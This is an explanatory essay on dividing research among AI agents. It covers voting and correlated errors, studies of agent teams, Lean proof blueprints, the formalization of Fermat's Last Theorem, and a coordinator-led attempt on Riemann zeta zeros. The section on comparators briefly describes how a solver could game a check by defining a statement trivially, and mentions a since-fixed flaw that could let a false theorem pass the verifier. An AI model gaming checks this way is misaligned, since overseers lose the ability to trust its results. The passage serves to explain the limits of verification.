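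The tiny subtasks are essential to this. If a worker with a 1% error rate per move made 1,000 moves at a time, only about one in 23,000 of its answers would be entirely right, and it would take a very long time for any answer to get three votes ahead.

This result may not generalize, because the Towers of Hanoi is an almost ideal problem for splitting. A complete description of the position fits in a line or two, and two workers' moves either match or don't. Most importantly, every worker's brief included the strategy. Models usually suggest this strategy themselves when asked, and a short computer program could carry it out without any AI. Meyerson and colleagues chose this setup to test whether models can execute a plan, separately from whether they can come up with one. They also report promising early tests in which agents proposed and voted on the splits themselves, but the task was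 multiplying large numbers, which people have known how to do for centuries.

MAKER is good evidence that small errors don't have to ruin a very long piece of work once somebody has a plan for it, but most research starts without one.

### When errors are shared

Voting helped MAKER a lot because its workers rarely made the same mistake. In two test runs on 10,000 random steps, GPT-4.1-mini never got the same step wrong in both. Even so, a few moves in the full puzzle were unusually hard for no obvious reason, and one needed 18 rounds of voting. The system threw out answers that were very long or badly formatted, because these tended to come from faulty reasoning. This removed some of the cases where the first two votes were both wrong.

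Other problems will gain less from being split. Suppose that, on average, one step in 1,000 leads every copy of the model to make the same mistake. Voting can't correct those steps, so the chance of getting 1,000 steps right can't rise above 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37%.

*Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) gives a formula for what such votes are worth. If any two votes have a correlation of ρ, then N votes carry as much weight as

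N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.5, three votes count as 1.5 and 100 votes count as just under two. Asking more copies of the same model soon becomes a waste of money.

Designers of voting systems sometimes assume this problem doesn't arise. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) treats errors as independent because each call uses a different random seed. A new seed can correct a chance error, but a misconception from training will still appear in most of the samples. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) takes MAKER as a practical example of how cross-checking can hold errors near zero, but its theory leaves out agents that are confidently wrong, which are the ones to worry about in research. Instead of counting votes, a model can compare the evidence at the point where the attempts diverge, as in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and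 LLM-as-Judge* (2026). This can recover a correct minority answer, unless the auditing model has the same blind spot as the majority.

Errors in different steps can also be linked. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026) describes a sales-tax task with five subtasks, where a wrong classification at the start can cause errors in later decisions about jurisdiction, rate and exemptions. The pⁿ formula can then be wrong in either direction. If five steps are each 95% reliable and fail independently, all five should be right 77% of the time. If every failure falls on the same difficult 5% of cases, the figure is 95%. If handoffs between steps add mistakes, it can be lower than 77%.

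Voting also needs a way to tell when two answers are the same. This is easy when the answer is short, such as a number. Wrong answers to such questions also tend to differ from one another, so the right one can win with less than half the votes. But three workers who try to prove a lemma may return three different proofs, and a vote can't show which of them, if any, are correct. Decisions about direction are even harder to vote on. If you ask 50 copies of a model which experiment to run next, the most common suggestion will often be the most obvious one, which somebody may well have tried already.

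### Work that has to happen in order

People often split work simply to finish sooner. How much sooner depends on how much of the work can happen at the same time, as the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out in 1967. If a fraction s of the work must happen in sequence and N workers share the rest equally, the job gets faster by a factor of

1 / (s + (1 − s)/N).

Suppose a project would take one worker 100 days, and 20 of those days' work must be done in order. Fifty workers could split the other 80 days' work and finish it in 1.6 days, so the project would take 21.6 days. That is 4.6 times as fast, with 50 times the staff. No number of workers could finish in less than 20 days, and these figures leave out the time workers would spend talking to each other.

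*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports the broadest experiment so far on whether teams of agents also give better answers. The experiment compared a single agent with four kinds of team: one led by a coordinator, one whose members debated as equals, one that combined the two, and one that simply joined the outputs of agents working separately. It covered 260 combinations of model, team and benchmark, with prompts, tools and computing budgets matched.

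| Task | Single agent's success rate | Relative change with a team (worst to best design) |
|---|---|---|
| Searching the web | 32% | −35% to +9% |
| Working at a command line | 34% | −19% to +2% |
| Financial analysis | 35% | +57% to +81% |
| Fixing software bugs | 52% | −15% to −2% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | −70% to −39% |
| Office tasks | 63% | −11% to +6% |

Averaged over all tasks, teams did 0.3% worse than a single agent. Only financial analysis gained much. Judging from the logs, it gained because one agent could read regulatory news while a second went through company filings and a third looked at operations, and a coordinator then combined their findings. To make a stone wall in Minecraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the blocks into place and crafted the wall. In the team, one agent researched the recipe, another checked the inventory and a third did the crafting.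 This split helped little, because looking up the recipe took only one step and every agent could already see the inventory.

Kim and colleagues conclude that separable tasks gain from a team and sequential ones lose. This is plausible, but their data fit at least one other explanation, which is that teams help less when a single agent already does well. Teams tended to stop helping once a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time. The single agent was above that level on the Minecraft benchmark, where teams lost the most, and below it on the finance benchmark, where they gained the most, so these results fit both explanations. The researchers had also scored each benchmark for difficulty and for how much each step depends on earlier ones, and the Minecraft and finance benchmarks scored almost the same, at 0.42 and 0.41. They arrived at the task-structure explanation by reading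 the logs afterwards. Single agents were also below 45% on web searching and command-line work, but teams gained very little there, so a weak single agent isn't enough to make a team worthwhile.

The statistical evidence is also limited. The full model explains only about 37% of the variation in results, and after the researchers accounted for having only six benchmarks, the single agent's success rate was the only clearly reliable predictor. Two of the benchmarks used only 20 problems each. The agents working separately had no way to compare answers, so their poor results are weak evidence about voting. The best models in the study, such as GPT-5, are also more than a year old. If the 45% threshold also holds for newer models, then as single agents improve, teams will stop being useful for many of today's tasks and will be worth using mainly on harder ones.

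The Minecraft results seem to conflict with MAKER, which split up the Towers of Hanoi, a task where each move depends on the one before. MAKER used the split to keep each worker's context short and to correct errors, not to save time by making moves in parallel. It could handle a million handoffs because each one was a short, exact description of the disks. In the Minecraft experiment, agents divided a three-step job and had to explain themselves to each other in prose. Sequential work limits how much time a split can save, but whether the split also makes the answers worse depends on what has to pass between the steps.

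### When the plan has to change

All of these experiments had a fixed goal, but in research the subtasks often change partway through. The best evidence about this comes from studies of people. In the 2010s, many researchers tried to do complex work with crowds of online freelancers, usually by fixing a workflow in advance. One group of workers divided up a problem, another did the pieces, and a third merged the results.

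In *No Workflow Can Ever Be Enough*, Retelny, Valentine and Bernstein (2018) studied 22 workers in six teams, each with a web-development project and a workflow. The workflows helped people coordinate, but as the teams learned more about what they were building, they needed to change the plan, and the workflow often got in the way. The researchers argue that this may be a basic limit of fixed workflows, because all sufficiently complex work requires such changes. Six web-development teams are too few to establish so general a claim, though the difficulty is familiar.

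The same group had already tried an alternative called "flash organizations", in which crowd workers have roles and a structure, as in a company, and can rearrange the structure during the project (Bernstein, 2017). Bernstein reports that these organizations completed product designs, software and games that crowd workflows had been unable to produce.

Builders of AI systems have borrowed heavily from this work. *Designing LLM Chains by Adapting Techniques from Crowdsourcing Workflows* (2023), for example, draws on 107 papers to adapt crowdsourcing methods to chains of model calls. A fixed chain of calls presumably has the same weakness as a fixed workflow. Goedel-Architect avoids this by revising its blueprints, but it works in Lean, where a proof that a lemma is false shows which part of the plan to fix. A failed experiment in biology rarely shows so clearly what to change.

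### Tests to try before splitting a problem

Most of these take a few minutes with a pencil.

1. Let one worker try the whole problem first. If a single agent already succeeds about half the time, a team may add more confusion than help.
2. Write the brief for each subtask and ask whether someone who had read nothing else could start work. If the brief has to explain half the project, try cutting the problem somewhere else.
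3. Pretend that every subtask has come back finished and correct, and try to assemble the answer. If you can't say how the pieces would fit together, you don't have a decomposition yet.
4. Compare the time it takes to check a piece with the time it takes to produce it. If nobody can check it directly, ask whether two attempts would be comparable and whether both workers would be likely to make the same mistake.
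5. Add up the work that must happen in order. If it comes to a fifth of the total, no number of workers will make the project more than five times as fast.
6. Imagine that one subtask returns a surprise, and count the other briefs you would have to rewrite. If the answer is most of them, wait until you know more before splitting, or give one person or agent the authority to change the plan as results arrive.

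## How does splitting work when software checks every piece?

Formal proofs pass most of these tests easily. A lemma written in Lean is close to a complete brief because it comes with every definition and assumption the worker needs, and Lean checks the proof. Some of the largest successful splits have therefore been in *formalization*, rewriting a proof meant for human readers so that Lean can check every step.

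### How a blueprint works

*Prove2Me* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the method with a theorem that Hao Huang proved in 2019. An n-dimensional cube has 2ⁿ corners. Huang showed that if you mark more than half of them, some marked corner has at least √n marked neighbours. On a square, for example, any three corners include one next to both of the others.

1. **Write the statements.** The main theorem goes into Lean with a placeholder where its proof should be, and so does each lemma. Huang's proof describes the cube with a matrix, a table of numbers in which each corner has a row and a column. Lemma A says that the largest eigenvalue of such a matrix (a number that measures how much it can stretch a vector) is at most the largest number of neighbours any corner has. Lemma B, known as Cauchy's interlace theorem, says that if you delete k rows and the matching columns, the largest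 eigenvalue of what remains is at least the (k + 1)th largest of the original. Lemma C says that for one particular matrix, half of the eigenvalues are √n and the other half are −√n.
2. **Record the dependencies.** Someone writes a proof of the theorem that uses the lemmas as if they were already proved. Unmarked corners are the rows to delete, and they make up less than half of the total. By B and C, the largest remaining eigenvalue is therefore at least √n, and by A some marked corner has at least that many marked neighbours. Lean confirms that this reasoning is complete, apart from a small extra lemma that links the matrix to the cube.
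3. **Let anyone prove any open lemma.** A worker picks one and sends in a proof.
4. **Let Lean accept or reject it.** When the last lemma has a proof, so does the theorem.

Someone can prove Cauchy's theorem without having heard of Huang's. The organiser doesn't need to know whether that person is a professor or a hobbyist, or whether a program wrote the proof, because Lean will reject a wrong proof from any of them. In ordinary research, coauthors have to understand each other's parts or take them on trust, which keeps most teams small. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, says in the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) that the mathematician becomes something like a program manager, who sets the architecture while people around the world "fill the holes".

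Splitting a proof only works if the statements don't change, because an edit to one lemma can break every proof that uses it. Prove2Me, the platform Chen and colleagues built for this kind of work, doesn't allow edits. When an agent working on Huang's theorem relied on a false lemma, a second agent submitted a disproof. The first agent then posted a new version with the missing boundary condition, and that version completed its branch of the proof.

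### Projects led by people

Mathematicians were using blueprints before AI agents could do much of the proving. In November 2023, Timothy Gowers, Ben Green, Freddie Manners and Terence Tao posted a 33-page proof of a central case of the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture. This case concerns sets of equally long strings of zeros and ones, where you add two strings digit by digit and 1 + 1 counts as 0. Suppose adding pairs from a set A produces at most K times as many different strings as A contains. The theorem says that you can then cover A with at most 2K¹² shifted copies of a single subspace no larger than A, where a subspace is a set that contains the sum of any two of its members.

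Tao led volunteers who formalized the paper in about three weeks. He and some experienced Lean users wrote the blueprint, and volunteers claimed lemmas in an online chat. Many lemmas were basic facts about entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and volunteers could prove them without following the main argument. The formal version was also easy to update. When another mathematician improved the 12 in the bound to 11, the group could change the number in the final statement and see which proofs stopped compiling.

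The Equational Theories Project, which Tao proposed in September 2024, split a far larger problem. An equational law is a rule for an operation that combines two things, such as x ∘ y = y ∘ x. Not counting rewordings of the same law, 4,694 laws use the operation at most four times. The project aimed to determine, for every ordered pair of different laws, whether the first implies the second, a total of 22,028,942 questions.

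For example, the commutative law x ∘ y = y ∘ x does not imply the associative law x ∘ (y ∘ z) = (x ∘ y) ∘ z. If x ∘ y is the midpoint of the numbers x and y, the order doesn't matter, so the first law holds. But 0 ∘ (0 ∘ 4) is 1, while (0 ∘ 0) ∘ 4 is 2, so the second law fails.

Nobody needed a plan that linked all these questions. One answer often settled many other questions, because if A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C. Volunteers wrote some proofs by hand and generated many more with search programs. Lean checked the proofs, so nobody had to read through them. Computer searches settled almost all the questions within weeks, but the last few took months of human invention. By April 2025, Lean had checked an answer to every question, and about 37% of the implications were true.

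Both projects split unusually well, one because its authors had just written out a complete proof and the other because its questions were nearly independent. In each, a leading mathematician chose the goal.

### An agent joins the team

*Numina-Lean-Agent* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a smaller team, in which a mathematician, a Lean expert and an AI agent worked together to formalize *Effective Brascamp–Lieb Inequalities*, a November 2025 preprint that the mathematician had co-written. Brascamp–Lieb inequalities limit how large the integral of a product of functions can be, given the size of each function. The agent was Claude Code, a general coding tool, running Claude Opus 4.5 and connected to Lean and to tools for searching Lean's libraries.

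The experts wrote hints and edited the blueprint, and the agent could revise it too. In less than two weeks of on-and-off work, the three produced over 8,000 lines of Lean. The agent introduced about 70 new definitions, lemmas and theorems, often because a step in the blueprint was too big to prove in one go.

The agent also corrected false statements. One lemma covered spaces of dimension zero. The agent found that the inequality fails there unless a certain parameter is also zero, so it added that assumption. This made the lemma true but weaker, so somebody has to check that it is still enough to prove the theorem. In the published version, the main theorem assumes that the dimension isn't zero.

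The agent failed completely on one proof because it couldn't convert a real number into Lean's separate type for non-negative real numbers, though the mathematics itself wasn't the obstacle. It succeeded once the workflow handled such conversions in advance. On a hard competition problem, it kept getting stuck on one key lemma until a sub-agent received that lemma alone. Liu and colleagues suspect the context had become too long.

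### Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days

Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995, after Richard Taylor helped him repair a gap. Since 2024, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London has led a community effort to formalize a proof. According to the *Fermat's Last Theorem Blueprint*, the goal for 2029 is to show that the theorem follows from results known in the 1980s, without yet formalizing those results.

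In August 2026, a team at Anthropic used Claude to formalize the whole proof in eleven days. Tianyi Peng, an Anthropic researcher whose group at Columbia University designed Prove2Me, had set out to test whether Claude could make progress on it.

The first attempts failed. According to Anthropic, the agents had some early success but soon lost track of the project's state and stopped collaborating effectively. DAPLab, a Columbia lab that lists Prove2Me among its projects, adds that they lost track of dependencies and duplicated each other's work. Two agents can easily formalize the same lemma in slightly different ways, and then agents using one version can't use results built on the other. The early work still supplied about 7% of the lines in the final proof, excluding automatically generated boilerplate.

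The team then switched to Prove2Me, which kept a graph of every statement and showed which ones still needed proofs, so an agent could find its next job without remembering the project's history. Anthropic found this particularly helpful against "memory degradation". Storing statements and proofs in separate files let Lean check them faster and with fewer resources. Each statement also had a description in ordinary language, which agents could search to avoid proving the same thing twice.

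In effect, the graph became the project's record. Unlike a prose summary, a Lean statement becomes a different statement if an assumption is left out.

The run began on 7 August. Dozens of Claude agents wrote statements, checked each other's statements and proved them. They followed a simplified version of Wiles's argument, which starts by supposing that Fermat's equation has a solution. You can use that solution to build an elliptic curve, called the Frey curve, with such strange properties that it can't exist. The proof shows this by linking the curve to modular forms, which are highly symmetric functions. The table lists the proof's main steps and the day the agents finished each one, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*.

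| Step | What it contributes | Day finished |
|---|---|---|
| Mazur's theorem | A set of symmetries attached to the Frey curve doesn't break into simpler parts | 5 |
| Langlands–Tunnell theorem | A first link between the curve and modular forms, using the prime 3 | 11 |
| The 3–5 switch | A way to use the prime 5 when the prime 3 doesn't work | 2 |
| Modularity lifting | The step from that first link to a modular form for the whole curve | 11 |
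| Ribet's theorem | The curve would require a modular form of a kind that doesn't exist | 11 |

The final proof uses 29,511 theorems and about 533,000 smaller lemmas inside the proof files. It runs to 13 million lines, or about 10.5 million without boilerplate, which is more than five times the size of Mathlib. Producing it took about six billion tokens (word-sized pieces of text) of model output.

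### False lemmas and bad estimates

Agents usually checked that a statement was true before anyone tried to prove it, which mainly saved them from searching for proofs that don't exist. On the last morning, a reviewing agent passed a false lemma because it had argued one case only in general terms. Another agent worked out that case explicitly and found a counterexample before anyone had spent time on a proof. All the agents ran Claude and might have shared a blind spot, but a counterexample disproves a lemma no matter how many reviewers have approved it.

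The agents were poor at judging how long things would take. On the morning of Day 5, they estimated in their shared plan that the rest of the argument for Mazur's theorem would take one to three weeks, but they finished it that evening. On Day 10, one agent took two hours and sixteen minutes to finish a step that another had expected to take weeks. They also underestimated some work. One agent expected a lemma to take days, but another saw that the proof would need Ribet's theorem, which they had estimated would take months. Bad forecasts did limited damage here because the graph always showed which statements had proofs. Most research has no such graph, so a researcher who misjudges progress may abandon a good approach or spend a year on a bad one.

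### What people supplied

The only Lean that people wrote during the run was the one-line statement of the theorem. They also offered encouragement and comments on priorities, such as Peng's "Jacobian as a scheme sounds high priority". This account comes from Anthropic, which was testing its own model, but the proof is public, so outsiders can check it. Buzzard reviewed the proof and said it proves the theorem with no assumptions beyond the axioms of mathematics.

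People had supplied much more before the run began. The agents built on Mathlib and adapted 106 files from the Imperial project and an earlier formalization of a special case. Most importantly, they had a known proof to follow. Wiles had found it after generations of failed attempts, and Henri Darmon, Fred Diamond and Taylor had written a detailed exposition of it. The agents still had to fill in thousands of steps that the literature leaves out, and they sometimes found a different way to prove a step when the standard argument was hard to formalize. But mathematicians had already established that the main theorems were true and that together they would be enough. Sumner's agents worked on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function without that assurance.

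So the run is strong evidence that AI agents can carry out and check an enormous plan, but it provides much less evidence about whether they could have come up with one.

It is also unclear how much Prove2Me helped. The failed attempts suggest that some shared record was essential, but Anthropic reports no controlled comparison, and the person who set up the experiment also designed the platform. Other ways of coordinating agents can also work at scale. *Formalizing Mathematics at Scale* (Rammal, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used thousands of agents on 26 textbooks, with a scheduler that takes dependencies into account.

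Chen and colleagues compare one of their own projects with an earlier centralized one. On the Prove2Me platform, six agents wrote 151,000 lines for a textbook on decision-making in 13 days, with subscriptions costing about $400. The centralized system used 30,000 agents and an estimated $100,000 to write 130,000 lines for a different textbook in a week. The six agents also ran newer models, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell from their data how much of the difference is due to the platform and how much to the models.

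### What Lean can't check

Lean can't check whether a statement means what its author intended. For instance, Lean's subtraction on natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0, and a formula copied carelessly from a paper may change meaning. A statement can also include assumptions that contradict each other, in which case it has a valid proof but never applies to anything. Chen and colleagues cite an audit in which only about 43% of the proved statements were faithful to their intended meaning.

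On their platform, people check a small core, made up of the main theorem, its definitions and the most important lemmas. For people who can't read Lean, a separate agent translates each formal statement back into ordinary mathematics without seeing the original, and the person compares the two. One translation showed that a statement about all n also covered n = 0, and that two sets in it didn't have to be related. Agents can add other lemmas without human review, since these matter only if they help prove the core.

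The Fermat run needed even less human checking, because the agents wrote the intermediate statements themselves. Suppose they had defined "modular" so loosely that every elliptic curve counted. Proving that the Frey curve is modular would have been trivial, but the next step would have had to rule out the curve without using modularity, which is as hard as proving the whole theorem. A bad definition in the middle can waste a lot of work, but it can't make a false final statement provable. The final statement mentions only whole numbers, addition and powers, so almost anyone can check it.

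Most research theorems are harder to check. To understand the Lean statement of the Brascamp–Lieb theorem, you have to read the project's own definitions for it, and perhaps other definitions they rely on.

A *comparator* is a program that makes sure nobody has quietly changed the statement or its definitions. Lean's *Comparator* works in roughly this way:

1. A person writes a short reference file with the intended statement and a placeholder for the proof.
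2. The program compiles the reference file and the submitted proof separately, in a sandbox that limits what they can do to the computer.
3. It checks that the two statements match, including every definition they rely on.
4. It checks that the proof uses only permitted axioms, then has Lean's kernel, the small core program that verifies proofs, go through everything again.

The reference file for Fermat's theorem imported only Mathlib. The comparator confirmed that the agents had proved exactly the statement in that file, using only Lean's three standard axioms. This full recheck was necessary because Prove2Me had compiled each proof separately, against the statements that proof relied on. An independent checker called nanoda also accepted the proof. The project also derived Mathlib's own version of the theorem from the proved statement.

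Someone still has to read the reference file. A member of the Lean community (2025) noted about a similar tool that you only need to check that smaller file for mathematical correctness. Tasks that leave a definition for the solver to fill in need more scrutiny. Suppose you ask for a statement S that is equivalent to an open conjecture, hoping the answer will be "true" or "false". A solver could define S as the conjecture itself and prove the equivalence in one line. The comparator would accept this, so its documentation calls for a further check, possibly by a person. The software can also have bugs. The release notes for Lean (2026) describe a July fix for a flaw that would have let a malicious program get a false theorem past both the kernel and the comparator.

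People may still learn very little from a correct formal proof. About two weeks after the Fermat run, the team asked Claude to assess the result, and Anthropic published parts of the answer. Claude called the proof unreadable as mathematics. The proof's versions of the major theorems cover only the special cases that Fermat's theorem needs, so other projects can't cite them as general results. About two in five theorem statements in the proof files repeat one from another file word for word, and one basic lemma appears in more than 300 files. The graph had kept duplication from ruining the project, but agents who each worked on a single theorem still rebuilt much of the same material. The Imperial project is slower partly because its goal is to produce general results that people can read and reuse.

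### Roadmaps that people own

*Tau Ceti*, from the Mathlib Initiative and Lean FRO (the nonprofit that develops Lean), is an attempt to build a library of reusable mathematics with AI agents. AI systems write all the code, and people control the roadmaps, which set out what mathematics to formalize and how to lay it out. A human reviewer must approve any change to a roadmap. AI reviewers judge each contribution against rubrics that people wrote, looking for statements that are empty or don't mean what they should. The rubrics also cover generality and reuse, which Lean's kernel doesn't check.

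The project treats AI-written definitions as untrustworthy at first. It expects trust to grow as other results use them, since a wrong definition of a curve or a group will probably cause trouble once someone tries to prove familiar facts about it. This is slower than running a comparator, but it can catch errors in the reference definitions, which a comparator takes as given.

Tau Ceti's organisers say they need deep mathematical expertise in every subject area to write good roadmaps. This is plausible, but Tau Ceti is still an experiment, and the Fermat agents managed their own intermediate statements with very little help. However, a proof of Fermat's theorem needs only lemmas that lead to one known result, while a library like Tau Ceti needs definitions that will suit work nobody has planned yet. Even so, Tau Ceti mostly covers material that graduate students in a subject would recognise,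 so its roadmap writers can generally look up the proofs.

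## How is work divided when nobody knows the route?

When Jarred Sumner asked Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis, there was no proof to follow or blueprint to split up. Someone had to guess which routes were worth trying, and most guesses would be wrong. Anthropic's *How the two-thirds argument was found* traces the August 2026 session from its first failed ideas to the finished theorem, and shows how one AI instance divided work it couldn't plan in advance.

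### What the agents proved

The Riemann zeta function starts from the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, where s can be a complex number, with a real part and an imaginary part. The function equals zero at infinitely many points, and the positions of these zeros determine how the prime numbers are distributed. Riemann guessed that every zero, apart from some well-understood "trivial" ones, lies on the critical line, where the real part of s is exactly ½.

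Nobody can prove this for all the zeros, so mathematicians try to prove it for as many as they can. They count the zeros up to some height and ask what share must be on the line as the height grows. In 1942 Atle Selberg proved that this share is positive. In 1974 Norman Levinson used a new method to prove that it is at least one third, and by 2020 others had refined his method to reach 5/12, or about 41.6%. Claude's proof raises the share to 67.2%.

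The proof builds on a 1973 argument by Hugh Montgomery rather than on Levinson's method. Montgomery showed that *if* the Riemann hypothesis is true, at least two thirds of the zeros are simple, meaning they don't coincide with other zeros. According to the paper that Alpöge and Furman take responsibility for, other mathematicians had recently shown that the half of Montgomery's calculation about primes doesn't depend on the hypothesis. Two of them had asked in print what would follow if someone could remove the hypothesis from the other half too.

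None of this brings a proof of the hypothesis itself any closer. Even a proof that 100% of the zeros are on the line would allow exceptions too rare to affect the percentage. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* quotes James Maynard of Oxford, who thought the result seemed to supply the "new real idea" needed for the problem it addressed, but saw no way for such approaches to lead to a proof of the hypothesis.

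### One coordinator and sixty launches

Sumner talked to a single instance of Claude, the coordinator, in a conversation that lasted a little over two days. The coordinator did almost no mathematics itself. It read each sub-agent's final message but rarely the files behind it, told Sumner what had happened, and chose what to try next. A sub-agent saw only its brief and the files the coordinator told it to read.

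| What the sub-agents turned out to be for | Launches |
|---|---|
| Attempts on the hypothesis that failed or went unused | 30 |
| Checking claims | 13 |
| Side results and tools for testing ideas | 7 |
| Work that helped the paper but not the main proof | 6 |
| The two core arguments | 2 |
| Writing the paper | 1 |
| Searching the literature | 1 |

Claude sorted the launches this way afterwards. At the time, most were just attempts to make progress. Two of the thirty never ran because Sumner interrupted them two minutes after launch.

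The coordinator also had a record of failed ideas from another session. About ten days earlier, that session had run roughly a thousand short-lived agents, which tried 650 ideas by Anthropic's count. They left a list of 106 ideas that had survived their own tests, with a note on what each one established. The coordinator read the notes and found no partial proof. Each idea was a restatement of a known theorem, a statement equivalent to the hypothesis, a numerical check of finitely many cases, or something close to a tautology. The coordinator then gave the list to sub-agents so they would not repeat those ideas. Nothing in the final proof comes from the list, so it helped at most by saving time.

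Nearly every research brief also required a control, a case where the Riemann hypothesis is known to fail. The Davenport–Heilbronn function, for example, has a symmetry like the zeta function's, but some of its zeros are off the critical line. If an argument for the Riemann hypothesis works equally well for that function, it must contain a mistake, even if nobody has found it yet. One sub-agent built a program to classify ideas by which controls rule them out, and none of the 106 ideas passed.

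Lean does something similar for a formal proof, but a control is a much weaker test. It can expose a bad argument, but an argument that passes may still be wrong.

### A day of dead ends

The coordinator opened thirteen lines of attack in the first half hour and several more a few hours later. Every one that ran ended in a proof that the approach couldn't work, a limit on how far it could go, or a reduction to a problem at least as hard as the hypothesis.

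Many of the attempts had run into the same obstacle, and Sumner took this as a sign of momentum. The coordinator told him that knowing where the obstacle was wasn't the same as "finding a door" through it. Sumner probably couldn't have seen that difference from the reports, so he depended on the coordinator for this decision.

Sumner then asked the coordinator what steps would bring a proof closer. It proposed six rungs, from a program that tests ideas against controls up to the hypothesis itself. Sumner wrote, "Let's do all rungs now," and the coordinator launched them in parallel, labelling the top one a moonshot.

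The rung just below the top was to construct a mathematical object whose existence would prove the hypothesis. Within half an hour, the sub-agent on that rung, R4, reported that this was as hard as proving the hypothesis itself. The construction required a certain quantity, computed from the primes, to behave like a number of dimensions, which can't be negative. R4 found that the quantity was negative on between a fifth and two fifths of the line in the ranges it examined.

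The coordinator told Sumner that the ladder had lost a rung, and then did nothing with the measurement for twelve hours.

### The brief that pointed the wrong way

About twenty-one hours into the session, when almost every report had been negative, Sumner asked for "more ideas and directions". One direction the coordinator then proposed was to treat R4's obstruction as something to count.

The idea uses a matrix that agents can compute from either the zeros or the primes. Each zero on the line contributes one positive eigenvalue. Zeros off the line come in mirror-image pairs, and each pair contributes one positive and one negative eigenvalue. The coordinator reasoned that showing the matrix has few negative eigenvalues would show that few zeros are off the line. It sent this plan and R4's files to a sub-agent labelled E2.

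The plan fails because agents can only compute finite pieces of the full matrix, and a piece can have fewer negative eigenvalues than the whole, but never more. E2 computed pieces using primes up to a million and found no negative eigenvalues. This would happen if there were no zeros off the line, but it might also happen if the pieces were too small to show them.

The same fact makes the *positive* eigenvalues useful, because if a piece has 75 of them, the full matrix has at least 75. Suppose a range of heights contains 100 zeros, and let a be the number on the line and p the number of pairs off it.

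1. Each zero on the line and each pair supplies one positive eigenvalue, so a + p is at least 75.
2. Each pair uses up two of the 100 zeros, so a + 2p is 100.
3. Subtracting the first line from the second shows that p is at most 25, so a is at least 50.

In general, if the number of positive eigenvalues is at least a fraction s of the number of zeros, then at least a fraction 2s − 1 of the zeros are on the line. For s = ¾, that means at least half of them. The argument holds equally well when zeros coincide.

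The ¾ comes from two totals that E2 could calculate from the primes without knowing where any zeros are. For N zeros, and in suitable units, the eigenvalues add up to about N and their squares add up to about 4N/3. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the number of positive eigenvalues is at least the first total squared, divided by the second, which is N² ÷ (4N/3) = ¾N.

E2 tested this before reporting it. Using primes alone, it got shares of 0.766, 0.762 and 0.757 at three increasing heights, close to the predicted 0.750. It also tried the method on made-up sets of zeros with few or none on the line, and the method never certified more zeros on the line than there were.

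The transcript published by Anthropic shows that E2 had planned little of this. Forty minutes in, its outline for the report had no section on positive eigenvalues. About an hour in, a script included an unexplained column for the fraction of eigenvalues that were provably positive. More than an hour after that, following a long silence, E2 wrote out the whole argument at once. The transcript leaves out E2's private reasoning, so it isn't clear when E2 saw how the column could be used.

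### From one half to two thirds

While a sub-agent was writing up the one-half result, Sumner asked the coordinator to guess his next request. It guessed that he would want two thirds, and three minutes later he wrote, "Push it to ⅔."

The coordinator saw two ways to do this and assigned each to a new sub-agent. One was to fine-tune the functions used to build the matrix, and the other was to get more out of the pairs. The brief for the second sub-agent, E2-pairs, set a target of raising the share of positive eigenvalues from ¾ to 5/6, so that the counting step would give 2 × 5/6 − 1 = ⅔.

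Getting 5/6 is easy if every positive eigenvalue is a whole number. No whole number λ lies strictly between 1 and 2, so (λ − 1)(λ − 2) is never negative, which means λ² is at least 3λ − 2. Summing over the n positive eigenvalues and ignoring any negative ones gives 4N/3 ≥ 3N − 2n, so n is at least 5N/6. But nearby zeros interfere with each other, and the eigenvalues aren't whole numbers. The coordinator thought this couldn't be repaired. It recommended that E2-pairs calculate further totals, such as the sum of the cubes of the eigenvalues, and predicted that the negative eigenvalues alone would not help.

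E2-pairs spent about an hour on numerical experiments, which contradicted part of the brief. It then proved an inequality that the brief had not suggested. Split the matrix into P, the part from zeros on the line, and Q, the part from pairs off it. If P has at most r nonzero eigenvalues and Q has at most b positive ones, then

r ≥ 2 tr P + 4 tr Q − 4b − S,

where tr means the sum of a matrix's eigenvalues and S is the sum of the squares of all the eigenvalues of P + Q. Here r is the number of different zeros on the line and b is the number of pairs. Two thirds follows in a few lines:

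1. All the eigenvalues together add up to about N, so tr Q is N − tr P. The first three terms therefore come to 4N − 2 tr P − 4b.
2. tr P is at most the number of zeros on the line, and the b pairs use up another 2b zeros. So tr P + 2b is at most N, and the three terms come to at least 2N.
3. S is about 4N/3. Subtracting it leaves ⅔N.

This argument reaches the brief's target without showing that the share of positive eigenvalues is 5/6. The proof of the inequality is only five lines long.

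The proof was nearly lost when an infrastructure error ended E2-pairs's run mid-sentence, four minutes after it had written the proof to a file. The coordinator found the file, checked the proof line by line, and restarted the sub-agent with a seven-item checklist for applying it. E2-pairs dropped one item as unnecessary and finished in eleven minutes.

The coordinator's preferred approach failed. Another sub-agent found that the sums of higher powers can't help without unproved assumptions about the primes. Fine-tuning the functions raised the 50% result only to 50.66%, but it also raised the new argument's result from 66.7% to the 67.2% that Anthropic announced.

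### Referees who couldn't compare notes

When E2 claimed one half, the coordinator launched three referee agents within ten minutes and forbade them to read one another's work. It asked each one to check for a particular way the proof might fail.

- Referee A had to check whether zeros outside the range of heights could add positive eigenvalues, and to try to build an example.
- Referee B had to check whether the calculation with primes secretly assumed the Riemann hypothesis.
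- Referee C had to check the counting, and to run the method on functions for which the hypothesis is false.

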